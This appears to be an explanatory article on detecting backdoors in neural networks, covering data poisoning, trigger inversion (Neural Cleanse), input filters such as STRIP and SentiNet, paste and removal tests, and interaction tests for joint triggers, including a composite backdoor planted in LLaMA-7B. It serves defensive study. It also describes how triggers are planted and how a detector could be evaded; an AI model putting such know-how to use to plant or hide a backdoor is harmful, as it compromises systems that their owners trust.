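# Testing candidate trigger features and their interactions to screen neural networks for backdoors

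## What is a backdoor, and why test a model's sensitivity to possible triggers?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training on examples. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be any pattern, value or property the attacker chooses. The network gives the answer its owner expects on a clean input, meaning one without the trigger, but gives the attacker's chosen output, called the target label, when the trigger is present. Much of the literature calls backdoors "trojans". Backdoors are a concern because many organisations pay someone else to train their models or download finished ones, which gives outsiders an opportunity to tamper with them. One way to look for a backdoor is to change parts of an input that might be triggers and record what happens to the output.

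Most of this research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. A classifier for handwritten digits takes the brightness of each pixel and computes ten scores, one per digit. A final step called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the predicted label. A change to the input can therefore change the scores without changing the label. If the softmax score for "7" drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the predicted label is still 7, so a tester who sees only labels will not notice the drop.

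### How poisoned data plants a trigger

During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights on labeled inputs to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the labels, summed over all the examples. The algorithm doesn't check whether the labels are correct. An attacker with access to the training data can copy some of the inputs, insert the trigger into the copies, change their labels to the target label and add them to the data. This is data poisoning, and the poisoning rate is the share of examples the attacker has altered or added. *CatBack* (2025) lists two other routes: changing the training code so that it inserts the trigger, and editing the weights after training.

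Poisoning leaves accuracy on clean inputs high because most of the training examples are unpoisoned. To keep the total loss low, a network must classify ordinary inputs well and also fit the poisoned examples, in which only the trigger reliably predicts the label. A network with enough capacity can do both. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), an early demonstration of the attack, found evidence of this in a poisoned traffic-sign network, where groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the trigger was in the image.

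The trigger in that network was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, placed on a stop sign. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, but the drop was larger for clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% to 82.9%. Gu and his co-authors also stuck a yellow note on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In a simpler experiment on handwritten digits, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner triggered the backdoor. That corner was always dark in clean images, so no ordinary digit would trigger it by accident.

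Tables of data are just as easy to poison. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a network to label records of computer traffic as benign or malicious. One of the 121 fields in each record gives the highest "time to live" among the packets, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. In this dataset, the field was normally between 62 and 64. The researchers set it to 66 in 1% of the records and relabelled the malicious ones among these as benign. The detector still classified 99.29% of clean records correctly, but its accuracy on malicious records fell from 91.34% to 5.19% when the field was set to 66.

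This seems to happen on more than one dataset. Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data*, attacked three types of network on several datasets by setting a single field to a value 10% beyond its normal range. With 3% of the data poisoned, the attack worked almost every time in all but one case, even when they used the least effective field. Their motivating example is a loan applicant who wants a model to predict that they will repay. Anyone with the training data can easily spot an out-of-range value, but a buyer who receives only the finished model doesn't have that data.

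Backdoors differ from plain mislabelling and from adversarial examples. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) excludes plain mislabelling, such as teaching a network that photographs of one politician show somebody else, because it involves no trigger. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters so that an untampered network gets it wrong, whereas a backdoor is something that somebody put into the model. *Neural Cleanse* separates the two by scope, since an adversarial change works on one image and a trigger works on arbitrary inputs. This distinction is less firm because some "universal" adversarial changes fool a network on many inputs, as noted in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's TrojAI research programme.

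### Why accuracy testing does not reveal a backdoor

Buyers usually check a purchased model by running it on examples held back from training and accepting it if its accuracy exceeds some threshold. A competent attacker designs the backdoor to pass this check. The held-back examples do not contain the trigger, so the hidden behaviour never appears and the accuracy looks normal. Gu and colleagues tested 90 poisoned digit networks, one for each pairing of a true digit with a false one. Their error rates on clean digits were at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and some were slightly below it.

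Overall accuracy can stay high even on a test set full of triggers. When Høyheim and colleagues put the trigger value 66 into both benign and malicious test records, overall accuracy fell only from 99.29% to 97.79%. Malicious traffic made up about 3% of their data, so the near-total failure on that class barely lowered overall accuracy. A tester has to break the results down by class and, above all, compare the same inputs with and without the suspected trigger.

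### Measuring the attack and measuring the detector

Four measures recur throughout this literature. Two describe the backdoored model and two describe the method used to find it.

| Measure | Definition | What one needs to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Share of clean inputs that receive the correct label | Correctly labelled clean inputs |
| Attack success rate | Share of triggered inputs that receive the target label | The trigger and the target label |
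| False positive rate | Share of clean items (models or inputs) that a detector flags | Items known to be clean |
| AUROC | A detector's accuracy over all thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | Items known to be clean and items known to carry a backdoor or trigger |

A high attack success rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the target label is much rarer without the trigger, or in a comparable model that nobody has tampered with. In the traffic example, the model classified about 95% of malicious records with the trigger as benign, but it also did so for nearly 9% of malicious records without it. Pleiter and colleagues found an extreme case on a physics dataset, where their trigger was a combination of ordinary field values that already made a clean model predict the target class for most inputs.

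AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Most detectors return a score, and the user flags every model that scores above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more backdoors but raises more false alarms. The curve plots the share of backdoors caught against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The TrojAI programme at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. According to Reese and colleagues, the competing teams then spent much of their time adjusting their stated probabilities, and the programme switched to AUROC. The switch has a drawback for anyone who wants to use a detector, because a good AUROC does not identify a threshold or guarantee a tolerable false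 positive rate at that threshold.

### Sensitivity analysis

Probing a model by changing its inputs is a much older practice than testing for backdoors. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how much each input contributes to variation in a model's output, and modellers use it in fields from hydrology to finance. In its simplest form, the analyst changes one part of a starting input, holds the rest fixed and records the model's output. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019) note in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* that if the output depends strongly on an input the analyst considered irrelevant, the analyst has found either an unknown fact about the system or a mistake in the model. This applies directly to backdoors, because a yellow square should have no bearing on whether a sign means "stop", and security analysts do not generally treat time to live as a key sign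 of malicious traffic.

In backdoor testing, the tester changes a candidate feature, a property of the input that might be a trigger or part of one. For the traffic detector, a tester could take a thousand clean malicious records, set the time-to-live field to 66, leave the other 120 fields unchanged and measure the flip rate, which is the share of records whose labels change. Given the fall in accuracy that Høyheim and colleagues measured, the flip rate would be at least 86%. The choice of value matters as much as the choice of field. Ordinary sensitivity analysis varies each input over its plausible range, and a tester who tried only 62, 63 and 64 would never have set off this backdoor.

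*Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) points out an advantage of changing one feature at a time: if the output differs, that change must be responsible, at least from that starting point. However, this design cannot detect joint effects. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, give the example of revenue, which is quantity multiplied by price. If both start at zero, raising only one leaves revenue at zero, while raising both produces revenue. Single-feature tests would miss a joint trigger in the same way, because it works only when all of its parts are present.

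Saltelli and colleagues represent every possible input to a three-input model as a point in a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. With ten inputs, all the points within reach lie inside a ball that fills only 0.25% of the space. This limitation matters less for backdoor tests than for, say, a climate model. A trigger with a single part has to override whatever else is in the input, or it would be of little use to the attacker, so a test from almost any starting point should expose it. The corners matter when the trigger has several parts, because reaching them means changing several inputs together.

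With 121 fields and one alternative value for each, there are 121 single changes to test, but 7,260 pairs and 287,980 triples. Kozlova and Yeomans describe testing every pair as increasingly impractical as the number of inputs grows. The standard approach in other disciplines is global sensitivity analysis, which varies all the inputs together, either at random or by a planned design, and then estimates how much each one contributed. It suits models whose inputs matter across their whole range, but it can miss a trigger that occupies one rare combination of values, because a random sample may never include that combination.

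### Screening an input and screening a model

Researchers use the same manipulations for two different tasks. Input-level screening decides whether a particular input carries a trigger, usually while the model is in service. Model-level screening decides whether the model contains a backdoor at all, preferably before anyone relies on it. (Searching the training data for poisoned examples is a separate job again, and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) treats it as its own category.)

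STRIP, which *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) cites as a typical input filter, shows how the first task works. It blends the incoming image with other images and checks how much the model's predictions vary. For an ordinary image, they vary widely because blending obscures its content. A trigger tends to override the images it is blended with, so predictions that barely change suggest a trigger. A pass applies only to that image. The model could still be backdoored, because a backdoored model behaves normally on clean images. The number of false alarms also differs between the two tasks. At a false positive rate of 1%, a model-level detector rejects one sound model in a hundred, while a filter in front of a traffic detector would raise about 19,000 false alarms over 1.9 million clean records.

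Input-level and model-level screening differ mainly in whether the tester has an example of the trigger. When screening inputs, the tester eventually receives one because the attacker uses the trigger. A tester screening the model usually has no example and has to guess or reconstruct the trigger, which is why candidate features are needed.

Access to the model varies in both tasks. *SoK* (2025) uses "white-box" for full access to the weights, the training process and the training data, "black-box" for the ability to submit inputs and see outputs, and "grey-box" for anything in between. Some black-box systems return scores, but *STEP* (2026) notes that others return only the predicted label. An input filter that relies on the certainty of predictions needs the scores.

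Access to data varies too. Model-level methods most often assume a few clean samples. Wang and colleagues use these with full access to the model, while *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses them with only the model's outputs and knowledge of some generic kinds of trigger. Other methods use no samples. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) queries only the last part of the network, and the language model scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the model's files.

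Poisoned data is the hardest thing to obtain. The method of Høyheim and colleagues needs a dataset in which some records already contain the trigger. A team that trained on suspect public data would have one, but a customer who outsourced the training may not. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (2025) adds that such a customer cannot be sure the contractor used the dataset it claims to have used. To test candidate features, the tester needs only permission to run the model, some inputs believed to be clean, and a reasonable guess at what the trigger might look like. The model's scores also help, because they can reveal a feature that pushes many inputs towards one class, but not far enough to change their labels.

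## How do you find a candidate feature and measure its effect on the predicted label?

In tabular data, a tester can try out-of-range values one field at a time. Images are harder because a trigger can have any shape, colour, size and position. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 784 possible positions for a 5-by-5 patch, and each position allows more colour patterns than anyone could try. Testers therefore use the model to narrow the search. If they have a suspicious image, they can locate the region that the model relied on most. Otherwise, they can compute a small pattern that makes the model assign clean images to a chosen class. Attribution methods such as Xplain instead score individual features, and scanners for language models collect candidates from text that the model leaks. Whatever the method, the tester still has to measure whether the candidate changes the predicted label on other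 images.

### Taking a region from a saliency map

A saliency map is a heat map of the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, compute theirs with Grad-CAM, an existing technique for convolutional networks. These networks turn an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how strongly the score of the predicted class responds to each feature map, and uses that as the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and keeps only the positive values:

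L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map, αₖ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that map, averaged over all positions in the map, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Chou and colleagues keep the parts of the heat map above 15% of its maximum and use them as a mask to cut out the region.

The mask often covers more than the trigger. In a face-recognition model, for example, the heat map also covered the person's face. To separate the two, Chou and colleagues split the image into segments, run the model on each segment and note which other classes it predicts most confidently. They compute a heat map for each of those classes and subtract its mask from the original one. The remaining region should matter only for the suspicious prediction.

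This method suits input-level screening because it needs an image that already contains the trigger. It also needs access to the model's gradients, and it works best on compact triggers. Chou and colleagues found that someone who can alter every pixel of an image can give the heat map almost any shape. In their experiments, changes to a patch that shrank the heat map also made the patch less effective, so an attacker limited to a patch has less control over the heat map.

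### Computing a pattern by optimization

Neural Cleanse, the method of Wang and colleagues, needs only the model and some clean images, not images that contain the trigger. It relies on the idea that a small change can move any image into a backdoor's target class, whereas moving every image into an ordinary class takes a much larger change. The method therefore treats each class in turn as a possible target and searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign clean images to that class.

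The patch consists of a pattern Δ, which holds the colours, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying it to an image x gives

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel completely. Where it is 0, the pixel stays as it was, and values in between mix the two. For a class y and a model f, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise

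loss(y, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

over the clean images. The loss is small when the model assigns the patched images to y. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so it penalises large patches, and λ sets the balance between the two aims. Because the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, an ordinary training algorithm can adjust it gradually. Wang and colleagues change λ as the search proceeds so that the patch still moves more than 99% of the clean images.

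The tester now has one mask size per class and needs to know whether any of them is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD) for this. They take the median of the mask sizes, measure how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is

index = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. An index above 2 marks an outlier, and only outliers at the small end count as signs of a backdoor.

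Suppose a digit classifier gives mask sizes of 12, 50, 54, 58, 60, 64, 66, 70, 74 and 80. The median is 62 and the median distance from it is 8, so the class with a mask of 12 has an index of 50 / (1.4826 × 8), or about 4.2. The next smallest has an index of only 1.0. The smallest mask is just 2.5 standard deviations from the mean, because that one extreme value inflates the standard deviation but affects the median much less.

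In the original 2019 experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. In the four models that Wang and colleagues had poisoned, each recovered patch appeared in the same place as the real trigger and looked roughly like it. For the digit classifier, the real trigger covered 16 pixels and the recovered mask added up to 12. The other two were face-recognition models whose makers had designed the triggers around particular neurons. Their recovered patches still set off the backdoor, but they appeared in a different part of the image and were far smaller than the real triggers. In one model, the mask size was 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. A computed candidate can therefore expose a backdoor even if it does not resemble the attacker's trigger.

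A small mask does not prove tampering either. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, the outlier test flagged the true target label and 23 others that nobody had attacked. Wang and colleagues reply that these labels are more vulnerable than the rest, but that means the index measures how easily images can be pushed into a class, not what made the class vulnerable.

The method also has trouble with large triggers. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, a white square larger than 14 by 14 produced a mask no smaller than those of ordinary classes. When the researchers planted nine triggers for one target label, a single run recovered only one, but three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%. The search is also slow, taking 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours on one graphics card for the model with 1,283 classes. The researchers reduced this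 to 1.3 hours by stopping early and finishing only the most suspicious classes and a random sample for comparison.

More recent evidence on this family of methods is mixed. Reese and colleagues report that trigger inversion, the general name for reconstructing a trigger by optimization, performed acceptably in more than half of the TrojAI programme's rounds. It struggled when several triggers shared a target label and when the trigger resembled ordinary data. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) tested Neural Cleanse on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, after adapting it to particular classification tasks. The paper concludes that the method fails here, because the search found a patch with a success rate above 99% for clean and backdoored classes alike. However, the mask size was about 9,900 for the clean model and between 600 and 4,900 for four backdoored ones. These are too few models to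 set a threshold, but the difference suggests that testers should judge a patch mainly by its size rather than its success rate.

### The paste test

Once a tester has a candidate, the basic measurement takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of clean images and record the labels.
2. Paste the candidate into each image at its original coordinates.
3. Run the model again on the altered images.
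4. Count how many labels changed, and how many changed to the label of the suspect image or the suspected target class.

The flip rate measures how many predicted labels change, but it also matters which labels they change to. A trigger changes them all to the same label. A patch that changes cat to dog, ship to truck and horse to deer has probably just damaged the images.

Large regions cause a further problem because they can hide the object in the picture. To control for this, Chou and colleagues repeat the test with the region's contents replaced by random noise. They record how many of 100 clean images take on the suspect image's label when the real region is pasted in, and how confident the model is on the noise versions. Both numbers are high for a trigger, because it changes many labels while the noise does little harm. A large but harmless region may also change many labels, but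 its noise version lowers the model's confidence. The detector learns the normal range of these pairs from clean images alone and flags anything well outside it.

On the face-recognition model, the paste test detected 365 of the 368 images whose trigger had worked and raised one false alarm on 400 clean images. It did worse on a road-sign detector, where it caught 114 of 134 and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean signs. The test relies on a heat map to choose the region to paste, and Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the road-sign network's coarser map, which is 12 by 12 cells instead of 16 by 16 and so tends to include unrelated parts of the sign.

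The same test also detected 333 of 338 successful attacks on a network that nobody had tampered with. These attacks used an adversarial patch, a printed or digital sticker designed to make an ordinary network classify an image as a toaster. A positive result therefore shows that a region overrides the contents of other images, which is reason to reject the input but doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

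Testers can also remove the region from the suspect image, fill the hole, and check whether the label changes. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential region and covers it with a box of neutral colour. Leaving the box in place lowered accuracy by as much as 10%, so a tester who stopped there would see many label changes not caused by a trigger. *Februus* therefore fills the gap with a plausible continuation of the surrounding picture, generated by a second network trained for this purpose.

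This repair reduced attack success from 100% to 0.25% or less on four image datasets and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two percentage points. Doan and colleagues built Februus to clean inputs so that a system such as a self-driving car could keep working, rather than to detect attacks, but comparing the label before and after the repair amounts to a removal test. The repair was less effective against a backdoor that worked only on photographs of 50 of the 170 people the model could recognize. It reduced attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%, and removing larger regions to reduce it further would have lowered accuracy.

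### Five measures that need only the predicted label

*Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) combines insertion and removal in one detector that requires no access to the model beyond its predicted labels. Let z be the suspect image, x₁ to xₙ the clean images and f the model. U(z) is the part of z inside a fixed region, and U(xᵢ) is the same part of xᵢ. The function paste(A, B) copies piece A into image B at A's original position, εᵢ is random noise added to every pixel, and 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

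| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | r = (1/n) Σ 1[f(paste(U(z), xᵢ)) = f(z)] | How often the suspect region gives a clean image the suspect image's label |
| Weakness | w = (1/n) Σ 1[f(paste(U(z), xᵢ)) = f(xᵢ)] | How often a clean image keeps its own label despite the suspect region |
| Sensitivity | s = (1/n) Σ 1[f(paste(U(xᵢ), z)) = f(z)] | How often the suspect image keeps its label when a clean region replaces its own |
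| Inverse sensitivity | is = (1/n) Σ 1[f(paste(U(xᵢ), z)) = f(xᵢ)] | How often that clean region gives the suspect image the clean image's label |
| Noise invariance | Inv = (1/n) Σ 1[f(z + εᵢ) = f(z)] | How often the suspect image keeps its label under noise |

Some of the names are confusing, since high "sensitivity" means that the label stayed the same. The value w is one minus the flip rate for inserting the region, and s is one minus the flip rate for replacing it.

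To illustrate the measures with invented data, suppose the suspect image looks like a 3, but the model labels it 0 because of a bright pixel near the centre. The tester chooses a central region that includes this pixel, takes five clean digits and gets the following labels.

| Label of the clean image | After pasting the suspect region into it | After pasting its region into the suspect image | Suspect image with fresh noise |
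|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Four of the five labels in the second column are 0, the suspect image's label, so r = 4/5 = 0.8. Two of the five match the clean image's own label (the 7 and the 0), so w = 2/5 = 0.4 and the flip rate is 0.6. In the third column, one label is 0 (s = 0.2) and two match the clean image's label (is = 0.4). The suspect image keeps its label in three of the five noise trials, so Inv = 0.6. For an ordinary 3, a small central region would seldom override another digit, so r would be close to 0 and w close to 1.

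The last clean image was already a 0, so it counts towards r and w whatever the region contains. Leaving it out raises the flip rate from 3/5 to 3/4. With only a few clean images, it is worth checking how many already have the suspected target label.

Now suppose the trigger is in a corner, outside the central region. Pasting the centre of the suspect image into other digits no longer transfers the trigger, so r drops to an ordinary level. But pasting other digits' centres into the suspect image leaves the trigger in place, so the model still predicts 0 and s rises to 1. The detector therefore needs to test pasting in both directions. It also needs more than one region, because the tester doesn't know the trigger's location or size. Fu and colleagues use 16 central regions, from 10% to 90% of the image's height, and 16 strengths of noise, so each measure becomes a list of 16 numbers.

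They then train an outlier detector for each measure on the values that clean images produce, and a sixth detector that combines the five results into one score. They use no triggered images to train any of the detectors. The procedure uses 30 clean images, both as images to paste into and as examples of normal behaviour. Another 100 clean images help to choose the threshold.

### How STRIP compares

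Fu and colleagues compared their detector with several others, including STRIP, the input filter that blends an incoming image with clean ones. In the original version, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, the filter makes 100 blends and computes the entropy of the model's softmax scores for each:

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

where yᵢ is the score for class i. Entropy is 0 when the model puts everything on one class, 1 when it is evenly split between two, and about 3.3 when it is evenly split among ten. The filter averages the entropy over the blends and flags the image if the average is too low. Strictly speaking, this measures how certain the model is about each blend and not whether the blends receive the same label. The two usually go together when a trigger is present, since the trigger makes the model certain of the target label every time.

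The tester needs only clean images to set the threshold. Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean images follow a normal distribution and pick the value that 1% of them would fall below. For one trigger on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30, so the threshold was 0.28. None of the 2,000 triggered images exceeded it. Across five combinations of dataset and trigger, the filter with this 1% setting missed between 0 and 1.85% of triggered images. It also worked against a translucent Hello Kitty picture covering the whole image, which is far larger than any trigger Neural Cleanse could find. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs, and the check then took 1.32 times as long as a normal prediction.

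Gao and colleagues identified a weakness. When a trigger works only on images of certain classes, blending in an image of another class can disable it. They tested a backdoor that affected seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and concluded that a user with no triggered examples for calibration would probably miss it.

Fu and colleagues compared their own detector with STRIP on 15 attack cases across five image datasets, with triggers ranging from a single pixel to sunglasses, lipstick, a photo filter and a slight warping of the whole image. Their detector had an AUROC between 0.924 and 0.992. STRIP ranged from 0.402, on the photo filter, to 0.967. It exceeded 0.9 in seven cases and fell below 0.5 in three, where it tended to rate triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones. It also did badly (0.457) on an attack that shifts every digit's label up by one, so that a 3 becomes a 4, because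 that trigger has no single target label that the blended images would share.

STRIP did best on a trigger made of two shapes that works only when both are present, scoring 0.967 compared with 0.965 for the five measures. Blending keeps both shapes in the picture, whereas a pasted region must be large enough to include both.

Some caution is needed with this comparison because Fu and colleagues chose the attack cases and gave every method the same 130 clean images. They believe that this small number hurt the competing methods most. But STRIP did well on sunglasses and failed on warping with the same number of images, so the type of trigger seems to matter more than the shortage of data.

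### What the noise measure adds

Four of the five measures move regions, and the experiments show the results without the fifth. This table gives the AUROC for four of the attack cases.

| Trigger | Images | STRIP | Four region measures | All five measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping | CIFAR-10 | 0.510 | 0.508 | 0.924 |
| Warping | Traffic signs | 0.424 | 0.746 | 0.992 |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | Subset of ImageNet | 0.875 | 0.835 | 0.984 |
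| Sunglasses | Faces | 0.918 | 0.906 | 0.986 |

On CIFAR-10, the region measures were no better than chance against warping, because a trigger that bends the whole image slightly has no distinct region to cut out. Testing noise invariance does detect warping, because moderate noise can destroy the subtle distortion while leaving the object recognisable. A triggered image then loses its label at noise levels that leave a clean image's label unchanged. This depends on the trigger being more fragile than the object. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade their detector with a distributed trigger that tolerates noise about as well as ordinary features do, though they had not found a straightforward way to build one.

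For a compact trigger, the region measures contribute most to the AUROC. Leaving out robustness lowered the AUROC for sunglasses from 0.986 to 0.571, while leaving out any one of the other four measures lowered it only to between 0.895 and 0.937. In eight of the 15 cases, robustness and weakness alone gave an AUROC above 0.9. A tester who can make only a limited number of queries could reasonably start with those two, which come from the same set of pasted images.

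The results at the thresholds Fu and colleagues chose are less impressive than the AUROC figures. The detector caught between 87% and 100% of triggered images, with false positive rates from 0.8% to 11.2%. Both the lowest detection rate and the highest false positive rate came from warping on CIFAR-10, where the detector would reject about one ordinary image in nine. On a digit classifier with no backdoor, using the detector lowered accuracy from 98.95% to 95.86%. That loss may be acceptable for a system that can pass doubtful inputs to a person, but it is large for one that can't.

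### Recent tests of STRIP

STRIP is still a common baseline, so several newer papers have tested it, and most show the same divide between patches and other triggers. *NCCR* (2025) gives it a detection score of 0.988 out of 1 for a patch on CIFAR-10, but 0.742 for a pattern blended over the whole image, 0.685 for a fake reflection and 0.645 for faint stripes. The scores on traffic signs are nearly the same. In audio, *STEP* found an AUROC of 99.97% for an added pure tone and 100% for an added natural sound, both of which work on any recording. A rival filter, SCALE-UP, which multiplies the input's values to see whether the prediction holds, scored about 50% on all seven audio attacks. *STEP* explains that making a sound louder does not amplify a trigger the way brightening pixels does in many image models. A manipulation that works for one kind of input has to be validated again for another.

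*IDEA* (2026) adapted STRIP to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and choosing where to click. With the threshold set for about 1% false alarms, the adapted method flagged 93.7% of the steps that contained a patch trigger, but at most 16.9% of the steps that contained triggers from any other family.

Unbalanced data is another problem, unrelated to the trigger's shape. *RPP* (2026) tested detectors on datasets in which some classes have far more examples than others. In one setting, STRIP's detection score fell from 98.5 out of 100 on balanced data to 63.4 at an imbalance ratio of 10 and 18.6 at a ratio of 200. This is probably because a model trained on such data predicts the common classes when a blended image is hard to classify, so its predictions for clean images are as steady as those for triggered ones.

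### What a paste test has to preserve

Every paste test assumes that the trigger still works after the tester cuts it out and pastes it elsewhere. In *Trembling triggers*, Pasquini and Böhme (2020) tested this assumption on a published face-recognition model with a square trigger. They altered the trigger in various ways before inserting it into 2,622 photographs, and recorded how often the model still gave the target label. The unaltered trigger produced the target label 89% of the time.

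Moving the trigger generally lowered the attack's success rate, but the rate had local peaks when the shift was a multiple of eight pixels, possibly because JPEG compresses images in eight-by-eight pixel blocks. Some shifts towards the centre of the picture made the attack stronger. Shrinking the trigger weakened the attack much more than enlarging it did. A tester should therefore paste a candidate at its original coordinates and size and, if the position is uncertain, try several nearby positions before ruling the candidate out.

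Covering part of the trigger also reduced its effect. Hiding the outer edge or the bottom right of the square reduced it no more than deleting the same number of pixels at random, while hiding the inner part or the upper left reduced it much more. A saliency mask that misses a thin strip around the outside of a trigger may therefore do little harm, but one that cuts off the important part can make a real trigger test negative. It is safer to cut out a generous region and then use a noise-filled control to check for occlusion.

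Colour and image quality mattered less. Changing the sharpness had almost no effect, and raising the contrast or opacity made the trigger more effective. Saving the finished image as a JPEG typically changed the success rate by no more than about one percentage point. Strong colour changes weakened the attack, but no alteration invisible to the eye brought the success rate below 50%. When eight volunteers held a printed copy of the trigger next to their faces in front of a webcam, it worked about as often as a digital copy in the same position, although the model's confidence was usually lower.

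The attack's success also depends on which images receive the trigger. It succeeded more often when the square did not touch the person's face, partly because those photographs tended to show smaller faces. Even the untampered model recognised smaller faces less reliably, and after the poisoning, many of the model's ordinary mistakes went to the target label. Pasquini and Böhme saw a stronger version of this effect in a second model, which estimates age. The attack succeeded just under 85% of the time with the full trigger and at least 40% of the time even when they covered the trigger completely. A tester who pasted in a harmless region and saw 40% of images get the same label might think they had found a trigger. Running the same images with that region blanked out would show that the model already favoured that label.

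## How do you measure whether two features act together?

Inserting only one part of a joint trigger can give a flip rate near zero, so a tester has to insert the candidate features separately and together, then compare the results. The basic design has four conditions, called cells: neither feature, A only, B only, and both.

### The two-by-two test

Let f be the quantity that the tester measures in each cell. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not add up to:

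interaction = f(both) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

Suppose a tester suspects that a yellow square and a blue triangle together form a trigger. The tester pastes them into clean images and gets these flip rates (the numbers are invented):

| | No triangle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|
| No square | 0% | 4% |
| Square | 3% | 96% |

The interaction is 96 − 3 − 4 + 0 = 89 percentage points. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* explains this kind of difference as one feature's contribution when the other is present, minus its contribution when the other is absent. Here, the square raises the flip rate by 3 points without the triangle and by 92 points with it, a difference of 89. The triangle raises it by 4 points without the square and by 93 points with it, which is also a difference of 89.

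The "neither" cell is zero for flip rates because an unaltered image keeps its label. It matters when the tester instead counts how many images receive the target label, because some receive it with neither feature added. Both single-feature cells include those images, so subtracting both cells removes them twice, and adding f(neither) corrects for this.

The sign of an interaction also shows whether two features reinforce each other or overlap. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) studied a model that described a photograph as "A dog playing with a basketball". The patches showing the dog and the ball had a positive interaction because together they contributed more to this description than the sum of their separate contributions. Patches showing different parts of the dog had negative interactions because they were partly redundant.

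In images, two large patches may each hide half of an object and together hide all of it, which produces a positive interaction without any trigger. The noise-filled control from the paste test shows how much of the effect comes from hiding the object. The tester should also use the same images in all four cells, since differences between images can otherwise look like an interaction.

An attack from *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows why the second precaution matters. LLaMA-7B was trained to name the emotion in a sentence, with a backdoor that made it answer "joy" when the instruction in the prompt contained "instantly" and the input sentence contained "frankly". With 3% of the data poisoned, the model gave this answer for 100% of prompts with both words, 1.30% with only "instantly" and 1.70% with only "frankly". These figures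 clearly describe a joint trigger, but they do not belong in the formula because the single-word rates exclude sentences whose correct answer is "joy", while the 100% includes them. Even an unpoisoned model answered "joy" for 16.5% of the prompts with both words.

The words also had to be in the right places. When Huang and colleagues put both words in the input sentence, the rate was only 1.62%. A tester who found the right pair but put them in the wrong places would have missed the backdoor.

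The formula works equally well for logits, the model's raw scores before softmax. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) applied it to two different factors, whether the prompt contained the trigger and whether the model's weights were poisoned. It measured their effect on the logit margin, which is one output's logit minus another's. Combining the trigger with poisoned weights shifted the margin by 15 to 27 points, and the interaction accounted for at least 86.6% of that shift. A buyer can seldom run this version because it requires an untampered copy of the model.

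### Three or more features

With three features there are eight cells. The three-way interaction is the A–B interaction with C present minus the A–B interaction with C absent:

f(ABC) − f(AB) − f(AC) − f(BC) + f(A) + f(B) + f(C) − f(neither)

where "neither" now means that all three are absent. *KernelSHAP-IQ* (2024) gives the general rule, known as inclusion and exclusion. The cell with every feature present gets a plus sign, and the sign changes each time the number of features present drops by one.

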